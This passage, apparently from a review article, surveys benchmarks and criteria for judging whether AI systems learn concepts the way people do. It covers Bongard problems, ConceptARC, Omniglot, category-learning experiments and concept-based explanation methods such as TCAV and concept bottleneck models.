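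Bongard-RWR uses real photographs to show the abstract concepts of the original puzzles. "Vertical" might appear as a tree, a building or a standing person. The set has only 60 problems, all assembled by hand. *Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) expands it to 5,400 with generated images. One AI model described each photograph, another wrote 15 variations on the description, and a third turned these into realistic pictures. Two people then checked whether each picture showed the intended concept. They agreed on 77% of the pictures, and they and the researchers rejected 30%.

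For each of 54 original problems, Pawlonka and colleagues made ten left sides and ten right sides and paired them in every possible way to get 100 problems. The resulting 5,400 problems cover just 49 concepts, and many share the same pictures. The two reviewers knew which concept to look for, so their approval shows that people can see a concept in a picture once someone has named it, which is easier than finding it among six pictures.

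How hard a problem is depends on the choice of pictures. If all the examples of "vertical" are trees, "nature" and "green" also fit them. Pawlonka and colleagues sorted the problems by how varied their pictures were and had models pick the right concept from 16 options. The best model chose correctly in 50% of the problems with the least varied pictures and 62% of those with the most varied.

The researchers tested four vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. With two concepts to choose from, the best model, InternVL2.5, was right 91% of the time. With 16, where guessing would give about 6%, it was right 57% of the time and two of the other models were right 19% of the time. InternVL2.5 did well on concepts of shape and size but scored below 50% on rotation, angle and contour. When the models had to put a new picture on the correct side, all four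 scored between 48% and 50%, no better than guessing. Some of them could recognise a concept in a list but could not use the examples to sort a new picture.

All four models are now about two years old, so the best current models may score differently on the same pictures. Pawlonka and colleagues also checked whether generated pictures were a fair substitute for photographs. As they added answer options, accuracy fell in nearly the same way for both kinds of picture. This is weak evidence, because more options make any multiple-choice test harder. Their comparison of individual concepts is more informative. Accuracy on the two kinds of picture differed by at most ten percentage points for 40 of the 54 concepts. It differed by more than 20 points for seven concepts, and the models did better on the generated pictures for those seven.

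### Finding a rule and applying it

To solve a Bongard problem, a person has to see the relevant features, think of a rule and check it against the drawings. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) tested these abilities separately on the original hundred puzzles. They recruited 30 people online to type a rule for each side of 99 problems, leaving out the first because it served as an example in the instructions. Twenty gave complete and serious answers. The researchers also gave all hundred problems to eight vision-language models, three times each.

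The best model, OpenAI's o1, solved 43 problems on average, and the next best, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 31. The best participant solved 68. Wüst and colleagues conclude that people are far ahead of the models, but Langenfeld and colleagues put the average participant at about 47, close to o1's average.

People and models differed more in which problems they solved than in how many. There were 31 problems that most participants solved but o1 did not, and 16 that o1 solved but most participants did not. Every model solved fewer than a quarter of the problems about spatial relations, while the best participants solved over 60%. On problems that depend on knowing a geometrical idea such as "convex", o1 solved about 77% and people averaged 54%. Two solvers with the same score can therefore have quite different concepts available.

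Wüst and colleagues then told the models the correct pair of concepts and asked which one applied to each of the twelve drawings. A model passed only if it got all twelve right in at least two of three attempts (o1 had a single attempt). The best model on this test, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, passed on 30 problems. This result sounds worse than it is, because a model that classifies 90% of drawings correctly, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get all twelve right only 28% of the time. Some mistakes were systematic, though. On the spirals, GPT-4o and Claude answered "clockwise" for nearly every drawing.

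In a third test, the models listed possible rules without having to choose one. The correct rule was on o1's list for 72 problems, but o1 gave it as its final answer for only 44. It also listed the rule in the third test and classified all twelve drawings correctly for only 14 of those 44. For many of the others, o1 stated the right rule but could not apply it reliably to the drawings. When a model explains its answers with a sensible rule, that alone is poor evidence that it used the rule to reach them.

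Langenfeld and colleagues used a different way to separate finding a rule from applying it. To test applying, they gave a model the correct rule and five labelled pairs of drawings and asked it to classify a sixth pair, holding out each pair in turn. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 83.5% of the time and GPT-4o 77.5%. To test finding, they showed the model all twelve drawings and asked for the rule. The gap between the models was wider here, with Claude finding 44 of 99 rules and GPT-4o 24.

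The researchers also built a system that checks its own guesses. A model proposes twelve possible rules and, for each one, tries to write a program that sorts the drawings. Some rules need a threshold, such as how long a shape must be to count as "elongated", so the system tries different values until the program fits the labelled drawings as well as possible. If no program gets at least 90% of them right, the model classifies the drawings by reasoning in words. With this system, Claude solved 51 problems, four more than the human average. The comparison is loose because the model also received the correct rules of other Bongard problems as examples.

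Programs helped most with spatial concepts, where exact measurement is useful. A program that produces the classification is also a faithful explanation of it, because anyone can read the program to see how it works. A model's written explanation can be that it separates spirals from other shapes when it actually uses some other cue. But a program's concept may still differ from the human one, since a measured ratio of length to width may put the boundary of "elongated" in a different place than people do.

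The puzzles and their solutions have been online for years, so models may also have been trained on them. To check for this, Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the positive and negative sides in the test of applying a rule. Accuracy hardly changed, and they conclude that memorization does not fully explain the results. However, they did not try the swap in the test of finding a rule, where a memorized solution would help most.

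New problems avoid this difficulty. For *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) generated 108,797 Bongard problems from 62 basic rules and combinations of them. The test set includes 24 combinations that do not occur in training. If the rule is "more outlined than filled objects, and the filled objects are above the others", some negative scenes meet only one of the two conditions, so neither condition is enough by itself.

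The newest model Xu and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, chose the correct rule from a list in 84% of the problems with new combinations, but wrote the correct rule itself in only 5%. On the simpler familiar rules, it chose correctly in 69% of problems and wrote the correct rule in 21%. The model was far better at producing examples of a rule than at writing the rule from examples. When the researchers gave it a rule in words and asked for a program to draw matching scenes, about 83% to 85% of the results were correct.

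The 5% probably exaggerates the weakness. Another AI model judged each answer against the intended rule, so a solver that found a different rule fitting all twelve scenes would presumably get no credit. The judge agreed with people on 94% of a sample of 400 answers, so marking errors are not the main reason for the gap. Without human scores on the same problems, we can't tell how much of the gap arises because the puzzles are hard to put into words.

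*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) gives the learner even fewer examples, with one positive and a few negative. Its title comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a linguist hears the unknown word "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and wonders what exactly it refers to. In the part of the benchmark that uses photographs of species, two current open models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, scored about 83% to 85% on average, and one or two points more when they reasoned explicitly about the differences between the examples. Scores generally rose with the number of negative examples, most of all for narrow biological groups. This makes sense because a single photograph of an owl fits "bird", "owl" and the name of the species, and only a negative example showing another species of owl rules out the first two.

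### ConceptARC

A Bongard problem tests a concept in only one setting. A solver that succeeds may have learned the concept, or it may have found another rule that happens to work for those drawings. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* by Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) addresses this by testing each concept in many different tasks.

ConceptARC builds on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver gets one more starting grid and has to produce the result cell by cell, so guessing almost never works. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only basic knowledge that people are born with or acquire early, such as an understanding of objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

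Moskvichev and colleagues chose 16 concepts from these puzzles, including "inside and outside", "above and below", "count" and "same and different". For each concept they made ten new tasks with three test grids each, for a total of 160 tasks and 480 test grids. Some later papers count each test grid as a task and report 480 tasks.

The setting varies widely among three of the tasks for "same and different". In one, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape, and in another, the lines that run in the same direction. In the third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they are not. Someone who solves most of the ten tasks in a group probably has a fairly general grasp of the concept.

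Moskvichev and colleagues made every task by hand because they doubted that a program could produce varied and interesting examples of a concept without already having a general understanding of it. The drawback is that the groups rest on the researchers' own intuitions about basic human concepts. People's success on the tasks shows that they can work out each rule, but not that they would group the three tasks above as cases of one concept.

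To measure human performance, the researchers recruited 482 people online and excluded 67 who failed very simple tasks or gave empty or nonsensical explanations. Most of the remaining 415 worked on one test grid from each of 17 tasks, with up to three attempts per grid. At least seven people tried each test grid. The researchers gave the same grids, written as text, to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to the two best programs from a 2020 ARC competition, which search through combinations of ready-made grid operations.

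People's accuracy averaged 91% across the 16 concepts, ranging from 83% on "order" to 97% on "clean up". The competition's winning program averaged 51%, and GPT-4 averaged 19%. On "inside and outside", people scored 91%, the winning program 57% and GPT-4 10%. The program's accuracy also varied much more across concepts than people's, from 77% on "extend to boundary" to 23% on "copy". Tasks are grouped by concept mainly to reveal this variation, which an overall score would not show.

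These figures are now out of date. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the test grids on its first attempt when it received them as text. People solved 73.0%, according to data collected for the 2023 study. This is lower than 91% largely because it counts only first attempts. When o3 received the grids as images, as people had, it solved 5.6%, or 29.2% if it could write and run computer code. The form of the input therefore determined whether o3 did better or much worse than people. Beger and colleagues also found that the rules models gave for their answers were less often the intended ones than the rules people gave.

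### Characters, constructions and alien figures

Cognitive scientists have designed other benchmarks to find out how people learn from so few examples, and they treat models as possible explanations of what people do. The best known is Omniglot, which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum used in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). It contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Twenty people drew each character, and the dataset includes their pen strokes as well as the finished images.

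In the main test, a person sees one example of an unfamiliar character and has to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the researchers' own model, Bayesian Program Learning, and 13.5% for a standard deep network. The model represents a character as a small program for drawing it, made up of strokes, their parts and how they join. From one image, it infers which programs could plausibly have produced the character, then scores how well each would account for the new drawings.

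Such a model can also draw new examples of a character after seeing it once. People did the same task, and 48 judges tried to tell which drawings came from the machine. The judges were right 52% of the time on average, and only three did reliably better than chance. This result is stronger evidence than a classification score, because a learner could recognise a character by some accidental feature but would have trouble drawing it convincingly from that feature alone. It still doesn't show that people represent characters as programs, since a different process could produce similar drawings.

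Other researchers soon improved on the classification results. In a 2019 progress report, Lake and his co-authors noted that many of these researchers had used an easier version of the test, in which the characters to choose from came from different alphabets, and that few had attempted the drawing tasks, which, like classification, require the learner to generalise from a single example.

In *Geoclidean* (2022), Hsu, Wu and Goodman used concepts built with ruler and compass from lines and circles that have to meet in particular ways. For example, a line might have to end where two circles cross, while the circles can vary in size and position. People saw a few examples of a concept and judged which new figures fit it. Some of the figures that didn't fit had the same lines and circles but broke one of the conditions on how they meet.

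People generalised well, which suggests that they noticed the geometrical conditions without instruction. The researchers compared them with networks trained on ordinary photographs and found that the networks' internal activity generally did not place the new figures closer to the right examples. Learning to recognise photographs had therefore not given those networks a human sense of geometry. The researchers did not train the networks on the task, so the result does not show whether they could have learned it, or how current vision-language models would do.

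In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2024), Zhou, Feinman and Lake studied "alien figures", invented creatures made by attaching simple parts to one another. People saw a few members of a new category and then either picked out more members or made new ones. As with Omniglot, the researchers compared people with a model that searches for a program that could have generated the examples.

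In the classification task, the model's answers were close to people's. Its settings also suggested which changes people were willing to ignore, such as a rotated figure or a part attached in a different place. This helps show where people draw the boundary of a concept, which a percentage of correct answers would not reveal.

The differences appeared when people made their own figures. Some completed a set, for example by adding the one combination of parts missing from the examples, and others rearranged the parts in ways the program model did not. A second model, which uses neural networks within the programs, captured more of these habits. A test with fixed answers would have missed these habits, because there is no single correct way to continue a category of aliens.

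## By what criteria is a learned concept judged human-like?

Most of the results so far have been percentages of correct answers, and two learners can reach the same percentage with different concepts. Cognitive scientists therefore separate performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, which is the ability the test is meant to measure. A student can do well by memorising last year's answers, or know the subject and do badly because the print is too small to read. Beger and colleagues point out that most AI studies report only accuracy and assume it is a good guide to competence.

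Researchers have used more than accuracy to judge whether a learned concept is human-like. The table lists six criteria, ordered roughly from least to most strict, since a learner can meet a strict criterion and still fail a more lenient one.

| Criterion | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the learner is right, compared with people |
| Examples needed | How many examples the learner needs to reach a given accuracy |
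| Order of difficulty | Whether the learner and people find the same concepts easy and hard |
| Pattern of errors | Whether the same cases and conditions cause mistakes |
| Consistent use | Whether the learner applies the concept correctly in many different cases |
| Stated rule | Whether the learner describes the same rule as people do |

### Accuracy and the number of examples

In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) measured accuracy and speed of learning. They made 64 pairs of unfamiliar computer-generated objects. On each trial, a person saw one object of a pair for about a fifth of a second, pressed one of two keys to say which it was, and found out whether the answer was right. The object's position, size, angle and background changed from trial to trial, and no image appeared twice, so remembering individual images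 didn't help. Fifty people completed 100 trials for each pair.

People could only guess on the first trial. They were right 65% of the time on the second trial and 87% on the hundredth, and they averaged 82% over all trials.

Lee and DiCarlo compared these results with 2,408 simple models. Each model turns images into lists of numbers using part of a network already trained to classify photographs, and then learns only a straight boundary between the two objects. The best model averaged 88%, better than the average person. However, of the 22 people who completed all 64 pairs, five beat this model, with an average of 92%. Whether a model is "at human level" can therefore depend on which people it is compared with.

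An average over 100 trials also hides how performance changes during learning. All 2,408 models did worse than people over the first five trials, although many had matched or overtaken them by the end. People needed about four examples to reach 75% accuracy and about six to reach 90% of their final level.

The number of examples a learner needs depends on what it knew beforehand. Adults have spent a lifetime looking at objects, and these models were trained on photographs. Lee and DiCarlo found that the choice of network layer accounted for 99.8% of the variation in how closely the models matched people, while the choice of learning rule accounted for less than 0.1%. So when two learners need different numbers of examples, they may differ in how they represent the images rather than in how they learn.

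A human-like learner also has to need about as many examples as people do. One that needs far fewer is more efficient but less human-like. When Jagadish and colleagues gave Anthropic's language model Claude 2 a version of the Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins experiment, its errors fell to zero on most category types within three blocks of trials, whereas people take much longer.

### The order of difficulty

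A learner with human-like concepts should show the same order of difficulty as people across the six types of category, with Type I the easiest, usually followed by Type II, and Type VI the hardest.

Jagadish and colleagues tested whether this order comes from people's experience of everyday categories. They had Claude 2 invent thousands of realistic sorting problems, such as telling healthy foods from unhealthy ones by their sodium, fat and protein content. They trained a small network on these problems to predict each label from the examples before it. This is called meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn new categories. After training, its connections stay fixed, and it works out each new category from the examples it receives.

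This network, which they call ERMI, learned Type I more easily than Type VI, with the other four types close together in between. Its error curves were much closer to people's than those of a similar network trained on artificial problems, with an average squared difference of 0.03 compared with 0.26. In the artificial problems, a learner could always separate the categories by adding up evidence from each feature. That method cannot work for Type II, the exclusive-or category, and the second network had as much difficulty with it as with Type VI. Claude 2 also departed from the human order, having more difficulty with Type II than with Types III, IV and V, even though it had generated the problems that made ERMI more human-like.

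ERMI still learned faster than people, and its performance levelled off after four blocks. Matching the human order is also fairly weak evidence about how a learner works, because different processes can produce the same order. An exemplar model can produce it if it shifts attention to the relevant features, as the earlier calculation for Type II showed.

Jagadish and colleagues therefore also tested how well eight models predicted people's individual choices, using data from a later repetition of the experiment that included only Types I to IV. They estimated that ERMI was the best model for 43% of participants. The rational model of categorization, an older account in which learners group objects into clusters, was best for 41%. The margin of error was about five percentage points, so the two models effectively tied. The exemplar, prototype and rule models were each best for 1% of participants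 or fewer.

The three traditional accounts could still predict people well despite these low figures, because the measure counts only first places. A model that came a close second for every participant would score zero. The ranking also changed with the task. In an experiment with more complex objects, ERMI came first for 32% of participants, an exemplar model for 24% and a rule model for 20%.

*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 15 experiments, including some on decision making and on learning the relation between two quantities. The results for the six types are the same as before, so they are not independent confirmation. Language models used directly as models of human behaviour again predicted people less well than ERMI did.

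For current AI models, the order of difficulty can be almost the reverse of the human one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains questions that should be easy for people but at least one of five leading models had got wrong. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions. They were least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and most accurate on questions about what is in an image (84%). Eighteen models were tested on the 136 questions that passed later checks, and averaged 98% on the mathematical questions and 83% on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

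This reversal partly reflects how the questions were selected, since each was included only if some model had failed it. It doesn't show that vision is harder than mathematics for models in general. The human order of difficulty also depends on the materials and instructions, as the experiments with the six types showed, so a model that matches it has matched people working under particular conditions.

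### Patterns of error

Two learners can find the same concepts hard for different reasons, so some researchers compare their results case by case. Lee and DiCarlo had 6,400 accuracy figures for people, one for each of 100 trials with each of 64 pairs of objects, and the same number for every model. The formula for their score appears in an earlier version of the paper, *An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans*:

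error = (1 ÷ 6,400) × the sum of (model accuracy − human accuracy)² over all pairs and trials.

Lee and DiCarlo then subtract an estimate of the chance variation in the model's own results. The square root of the score is roughly the typical gap between the model and people. For the best 1% of models, this gap was about 8 percentage points. Because the human data were limited, even a perfect model of people would have shown a gap of about 5 points. The best models came close to this, but all 2,408 models were still statistically distinguishable from people.

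In their second experiment, people practised with a single image of each object and then had to recognise altered versions. The 36 tests covered nine kinds of change at four strengths each. People recognised the object almost perfectly when it moved, rotated within the picture, or appeared with a different background or contrast. They did less well with some changes of size, with strong blur, and when the object turned to show a different side. The models that had done best in the first experiment were less accurate than people when the image was blurred or noisy, when parts of the object were missing, and when its size changed.

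Results like these show which changes a learner ignores when identifying an object, which an overall score would hide. But the results are averages over many people, and Lee and DiCarlo found that some people were reliably better learners than others, so a model could match the average without resembling any one person.

Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, compared 24 children aged five to seven with a neural network. The learners had to work out made-up categories, such as "modi", whose members shared a shape, size or surface pattern. They saw six pairs of objects for each category, and the researchers labelled one, three or all six pairs. In high-alignment pairs, the feature that mattered was easy to see. For example, two objects might be identical except for their size. In low-alignment pairs, other features made it harder to see.

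The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new objects, averaged over the three amounts of labelling.

| Feature that defines the category | Children, high alignment | Network, high alignment | Children, low alignment | Network, low alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 86 | 90 | 55 | 100 |
| Shape | 97 | 67 | 88 | 58 |
| Pattern | 98 | 82 | 79 | 88 |

The overall averages are similar, at about 84% for the children and 81% for the network. But the children were best at shape and worst at size, and the network was the other way round. Low alignment greatly reduced the children's accuracy on size but hardly affected it on shape. It affected the network mainly when shape defined the category. With high alignment, extra labels raised the network's accuracy on shape from 53% to 80%, but with low alignment they made almost no difference. Extra labels did not reliably help the children.

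Qiu and Leong conclude that researchers should test whether a model shows the same trade-offs as people when conditions change, rather than whether it matches them on average. This test is stricter because a learner that relies on a different feature will usually behave differently from people in some condition. If the study had used only patterned categories, the children and the network would have looked much more alike.

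The comparison has weaknesses. Each combination of feature, alignment and labelling had only about eight children. The researchers call the design "species-fair", meaning that both learners faced comparable conditions, but for unlabelled pairs they told the network whether the two objects belonged to the same category, while the children just heard "Look at these!" They also scored the children on how many of the six category members they identified, but scored the network on every image, including those outside the category. The opposite results for size and shape are large enough to be convincing, but small differences between the two learners are weak evidence.

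### Consistent use in varied cases

In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, Odouard and Mitchell (2022) argue that understanding a concept means being able to use it in varied contexts. We assume that a person who recognises that one object is inside another could do the same with different objects. Odouard and Mitchell warn against assuming this of AI systems, which often find shortcuts that work only for particular test items. They therefore recommend that an evaluation choose a concept and test it in many different forms. They tried this on ARC and on RAVEN, a set of pattern-completion puzzles based on a well-known intelligence test, and report that it revealed things about AI systems that ordinary test sets would have hidden.

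They and Moskvichev later built ConceptARC on this principle. When Beger and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the grids as text and let it run code, it did slightly better than people overall. It solved 80% of the "count" test grids, compared with 61% for people, but 47% of the "clean up" grids, compared with 89% for people.

However, a low score on a group of tasks may have nothing to do with the concept. Beger and colleagues note that the answer to a "count" task is often a single row or column, whereas a "clean up" task requires the solver to reproduce nearly the whole grid without a mistake. A solver could understand both concepts equally well and still do worse on "clean up".

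Kelly and colleagues measured a narrower kind of consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* has 136 families of four questions each, 544 in all. The questions in a family test the same skill with small changes, such as different names, a different order of clauses or a different layout. The researchers asked a model each question six times and calculated the probability that four answers, picked at random from those six, would all be right. If c of the six answers are right, this probability is

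(number of ways to choose 4 of the c right answers) ÷ (number of ways to choose 4 of the 6 answers).

If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, the probability for that question is 5 ÷ 15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of the probabilities for its four questions. A model that always answers three of the questions correctly and gets the fourth right five times out of six therefore scores only 33% for the family, even though 23 of its 24 answers (96%) are right.

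The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 97.8% on single answers and 92.4% on families. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind on single answers but 29.4 points behind on families. The weakest of the 18 models scored 69% on single answers and 19% on families, even though it could answer at least one question in nearly every family.

A model that lacked a concept should fail most of the questions in a family, but this rarely happened. Among the best 12 models, the mistakes in a family usually came from only one of its four questions. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and did well on the other three. All four questions shared the concept, so something else about that variant was probably hard for them. Kelly and colleagues attribute about 73% of all wrong answers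 to errors in seeing, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

We also don't know how consistent people are on this test, because they answered only one question from each family, and each person answered it once. They were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept. Someone with that accuracy who made mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. People's mistakes are probably not random, so the true figure could be much higher, but near-perfect consistency still may not be human-like. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students, for example, changed their minds about what counts as furniture. Kelly and colleagues designed their test to find out whether people can rely on a model, not whether it has the same concepts as people.

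### The stated rule

A solver can give the right answer for a reason that would never occur to most people. To find out how often this happens, Beger and colleagues asked o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to solve each ConceptARC task and state the rule they had found. The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. For comparison, the researchers used unpublished data from the original ConceptARC study, in which people saw images and described their rules in words.

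The team sorted the rules into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept the designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the worked examples but uses something else. A wrong rule does not fit the examples. To check the method, four team members independently classified 192 of the rules, and pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

In one task, the goal is to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits the worked examples only because of the arbitrary colour numbers, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Claude looked for the rarest numbers and took the second smallest. Its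 answer happened to be right, so an accuracy score would have treated it the same as a person who chose the middle colour.

With text, Gemini solved up to 66.0% of the test grids and Claude 60.2%, so only o3, at 77.1%, did better than people. The detailed comparison of all three models' rules uses the runs shown in the table, in which the models could also write and run code. Access to code slightly lowered their accuracy on text. The table's last four columns divide up the correct answers.

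| Solver | Test grids solved (%) | Intended rule (%) | Unintended rule (%) | Wrong rule (%) | Not classifiable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. In the runs without code, where o3 was most accurate, the share was about 32%. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on text overestimates how far the models reason with the intended abstractions.

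The human figure is uncertain because, for 19% of people's correct answers, the team could not classify the rule, which was either missing or too vague. If we leave these answers out, the human share of unintended or wrong rules rises to about 9%. If none of them had been based on the intended rule, the share would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That extreme is unlikely, but more complete human data could narrow the gap considerably. The original study also collected no rules for people's wrong answers, so we can't compare how often people and models found the right rule but applied it incorrectly.

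For 476 of the 480 test grids, at least one person stated the intended rule. This is good evidence that these rules are natural for people, although it doesn't show that everyone would choose the same rule.

With images, accuracy on the final grids instead understated how often the models found the right concept. When o3 could use code, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids but produced the right answer for only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%, and for Claude 14.4% and 6.9%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place.

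People worked from images, whereas the models did best with numbers, and this may explain part of the difference in their rules. Beger and colleagues found that people more often used words such as "object" and "shape", while models more often used "cell", "row" and "value". People given the puzzles as tables of numbers might also talk about rows and values. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but reply that earlier studies used the same number grids when they credited AI models with human-like abstraction, so it is fair to check that claim on the same material.

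They also did not analyse the rules of any model newer than their three, which all date from 2025. They did run a small test on a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". The intended rules stayed the same, but the model's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They suggest that the model had become too used to the numbers during training. The test is preliminary and does not show which rules GPT-5.2 used, but it is a simple way to check whether a solver depends on something that should be irrelevant.

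A stated rule can mislead in two further ways. People can use a concept without being able to describe it, so a poor description does not prove that the concept is missing. A solver can also give a good description that it did not use to reach its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's rule matched the grid it had produced, even when the grid was wrong, and found that it did in more than 90% of the cases they could judge. They take this as evidence that the rules are a reasonable guide to the models' reasoning, but a rule can match a grid without having played any part in producing it. To find out whether the model used the rule, researchers have to examine its internal computations or change them.

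## How do concept-based explanations work, and what do they claim about human concepts?

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and the last layer gives a score for each possible answer. These lists are the network's internal activity, and each position in a list is a unit, or neuron. Many explanation methods produce a heat map of the parts of a picture that mattered most to the answer. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that knowing where the important pixels are may not be enough to understand what the network has detected there. A bright patch over a parrot's head could mean that the network detected the beak, the colour of the feathers or the shape of the skull.

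Concept-based explanations try to answer that question by linking the network's numbers to concepts. Poeta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of result. An explanation may relate a concept to an answer ("a beak counts towards parrot"), match a concept to a particular unit, or show which parts of the input a learned concept responds to. Some methods analyse a network after training, and others build the concepts into the network from the start.

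### Concept activation vectors

Suppose a network classifies photographs of animals, and a researcher wants to know whether stripes raise its score for "zebra". In Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, the researcher first chooses some pictures of striped things and some random pictures. The researcher then runs them all through the network and records the activity at one layer.

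The next step is to train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activity apart. As Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write it, the classifier multiplies each number in the activity z by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and answers "striped" if the total is above zero:

w · z + β > 0.

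The activity patterns whose total is zero form a flat boundary. The list of weights, w, is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side. The concept activation vector, v, is w scaled to length 1.

The researcher then takes photographs of zebras and calculates, for each one, how the zebra score would change if the activity moved slightly in the direction of v. This is the slope

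S = (gradient of the zebra score) · v,

where the gradient lists how fast the score rises as each unit's activity rises. The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which the slope is positive:

TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S > 0) ÷ (number of zebra photographs).

For a layer with only two units, v might be (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1), the slope is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so the photograph counts. If the gradient for another is (−1, 1), the slope is −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, so that photograph does not count. If 80 out of 100 photographs count, the TCAV score is 0.8.

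The score does not depend on the size of the slopes, so a concept that affects every photograph only slightly gets 1.0, the same as one that affects them all strongly. If the layer feeds directly into a linear final step, the gradient is the same for every photograph and the score can only be 0 or 1. A direction that has nothing to do with stripes can also get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with many sets of random pictures and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5.

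A more basic difficulty is that the direction depends on the examples. If most of the striped pictures show fabric, the classifier may have found a direction for fabric rather than stripes. *Beyond Decodability* (Chrupała, 2026) notes that correlated features can distort the results of any method that reads a feature out of a model's activity, and that such methods don't allow a direct comparison of how much different features contribute. The paper proposes the reverse, which is to predict the activity from a list of understandable features and measure how much each one adds to the prediction.

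### Network Dissection

In 2017 David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which looks for a concept that matches each unit. It needs a probe dataset, separate from the training data, in which people have outlined and labelled things such as lamps and trees. In the image networks it was designed for, a unit responds separately at each position in a picture, so its responses form a map.

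The method keeps only a unit's strongest responses, the top 0.5% of all positions in the dataset, and compares the regions where they occur with the regions people have outlined. The measure of overlap is called intersection over union:

overlap = (area in both regions) ÷ (area in at least one of them),

with both areas added up over all the pictures. Suppose a unit's strong responses cover 30,000 pixels, the lamps cover 40,000, and 20,000 pixels belong to both. The two regions together cover 50,000 pixels, so the overlap is 0.4.

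Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap was above 0.04. If the unit's regions and the lamps have the same total area, the unit can count as a lamp detector when only about 8% of its strongest responses fall on lamps. "Lamp" can then be the best available label and still describe the unit badly. The method also can't find a concept that nobody labelled, and it doesn't measure whether the unit affects the network's answer.

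Matching concepts to single units is also limited because networks often distribute information about a concept across many units (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024, *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*). Later methods therefore usually give every unit in a layer a weight, as TCAV does.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has to express its input as a list of named concepts before it can answer. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, reviewed more than 100 papers on these models. The first part of the model takes an input and predicts a strength for each concept, usually between 0 and 1. The second part computes the answer from those strengths alone. It is most often linear, so the score for an answer is

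score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ,

where c₁ to cₖ are the concept strengths, w₁ to wₖ are weights learned for that answer, and b is a constant. Each product of a weight and a strength is that concept's contribution to the score.

Knab and colleagues give the example of a living room photograph in which the model wrongly detects a bed. The table uses their concept strengths with invented weights and sets b to zero.

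| Concept | Strength | Weight for "living room" | Contribution | Weight for "bedroom" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Indoor | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Bed | 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 0.6 | | 2.4 |

The model answers "bedroom". A user who sees that there is no bed can set the bed concept's strength to 0, which changes the totals to 2.2 for "living room" and 1.6 for "bedroom" and corrects the answer without retraining. The table also shows that a list of strong concepts is not enough to explain an answer, since "indoor" adds the most to both scores but does not help decide between them.

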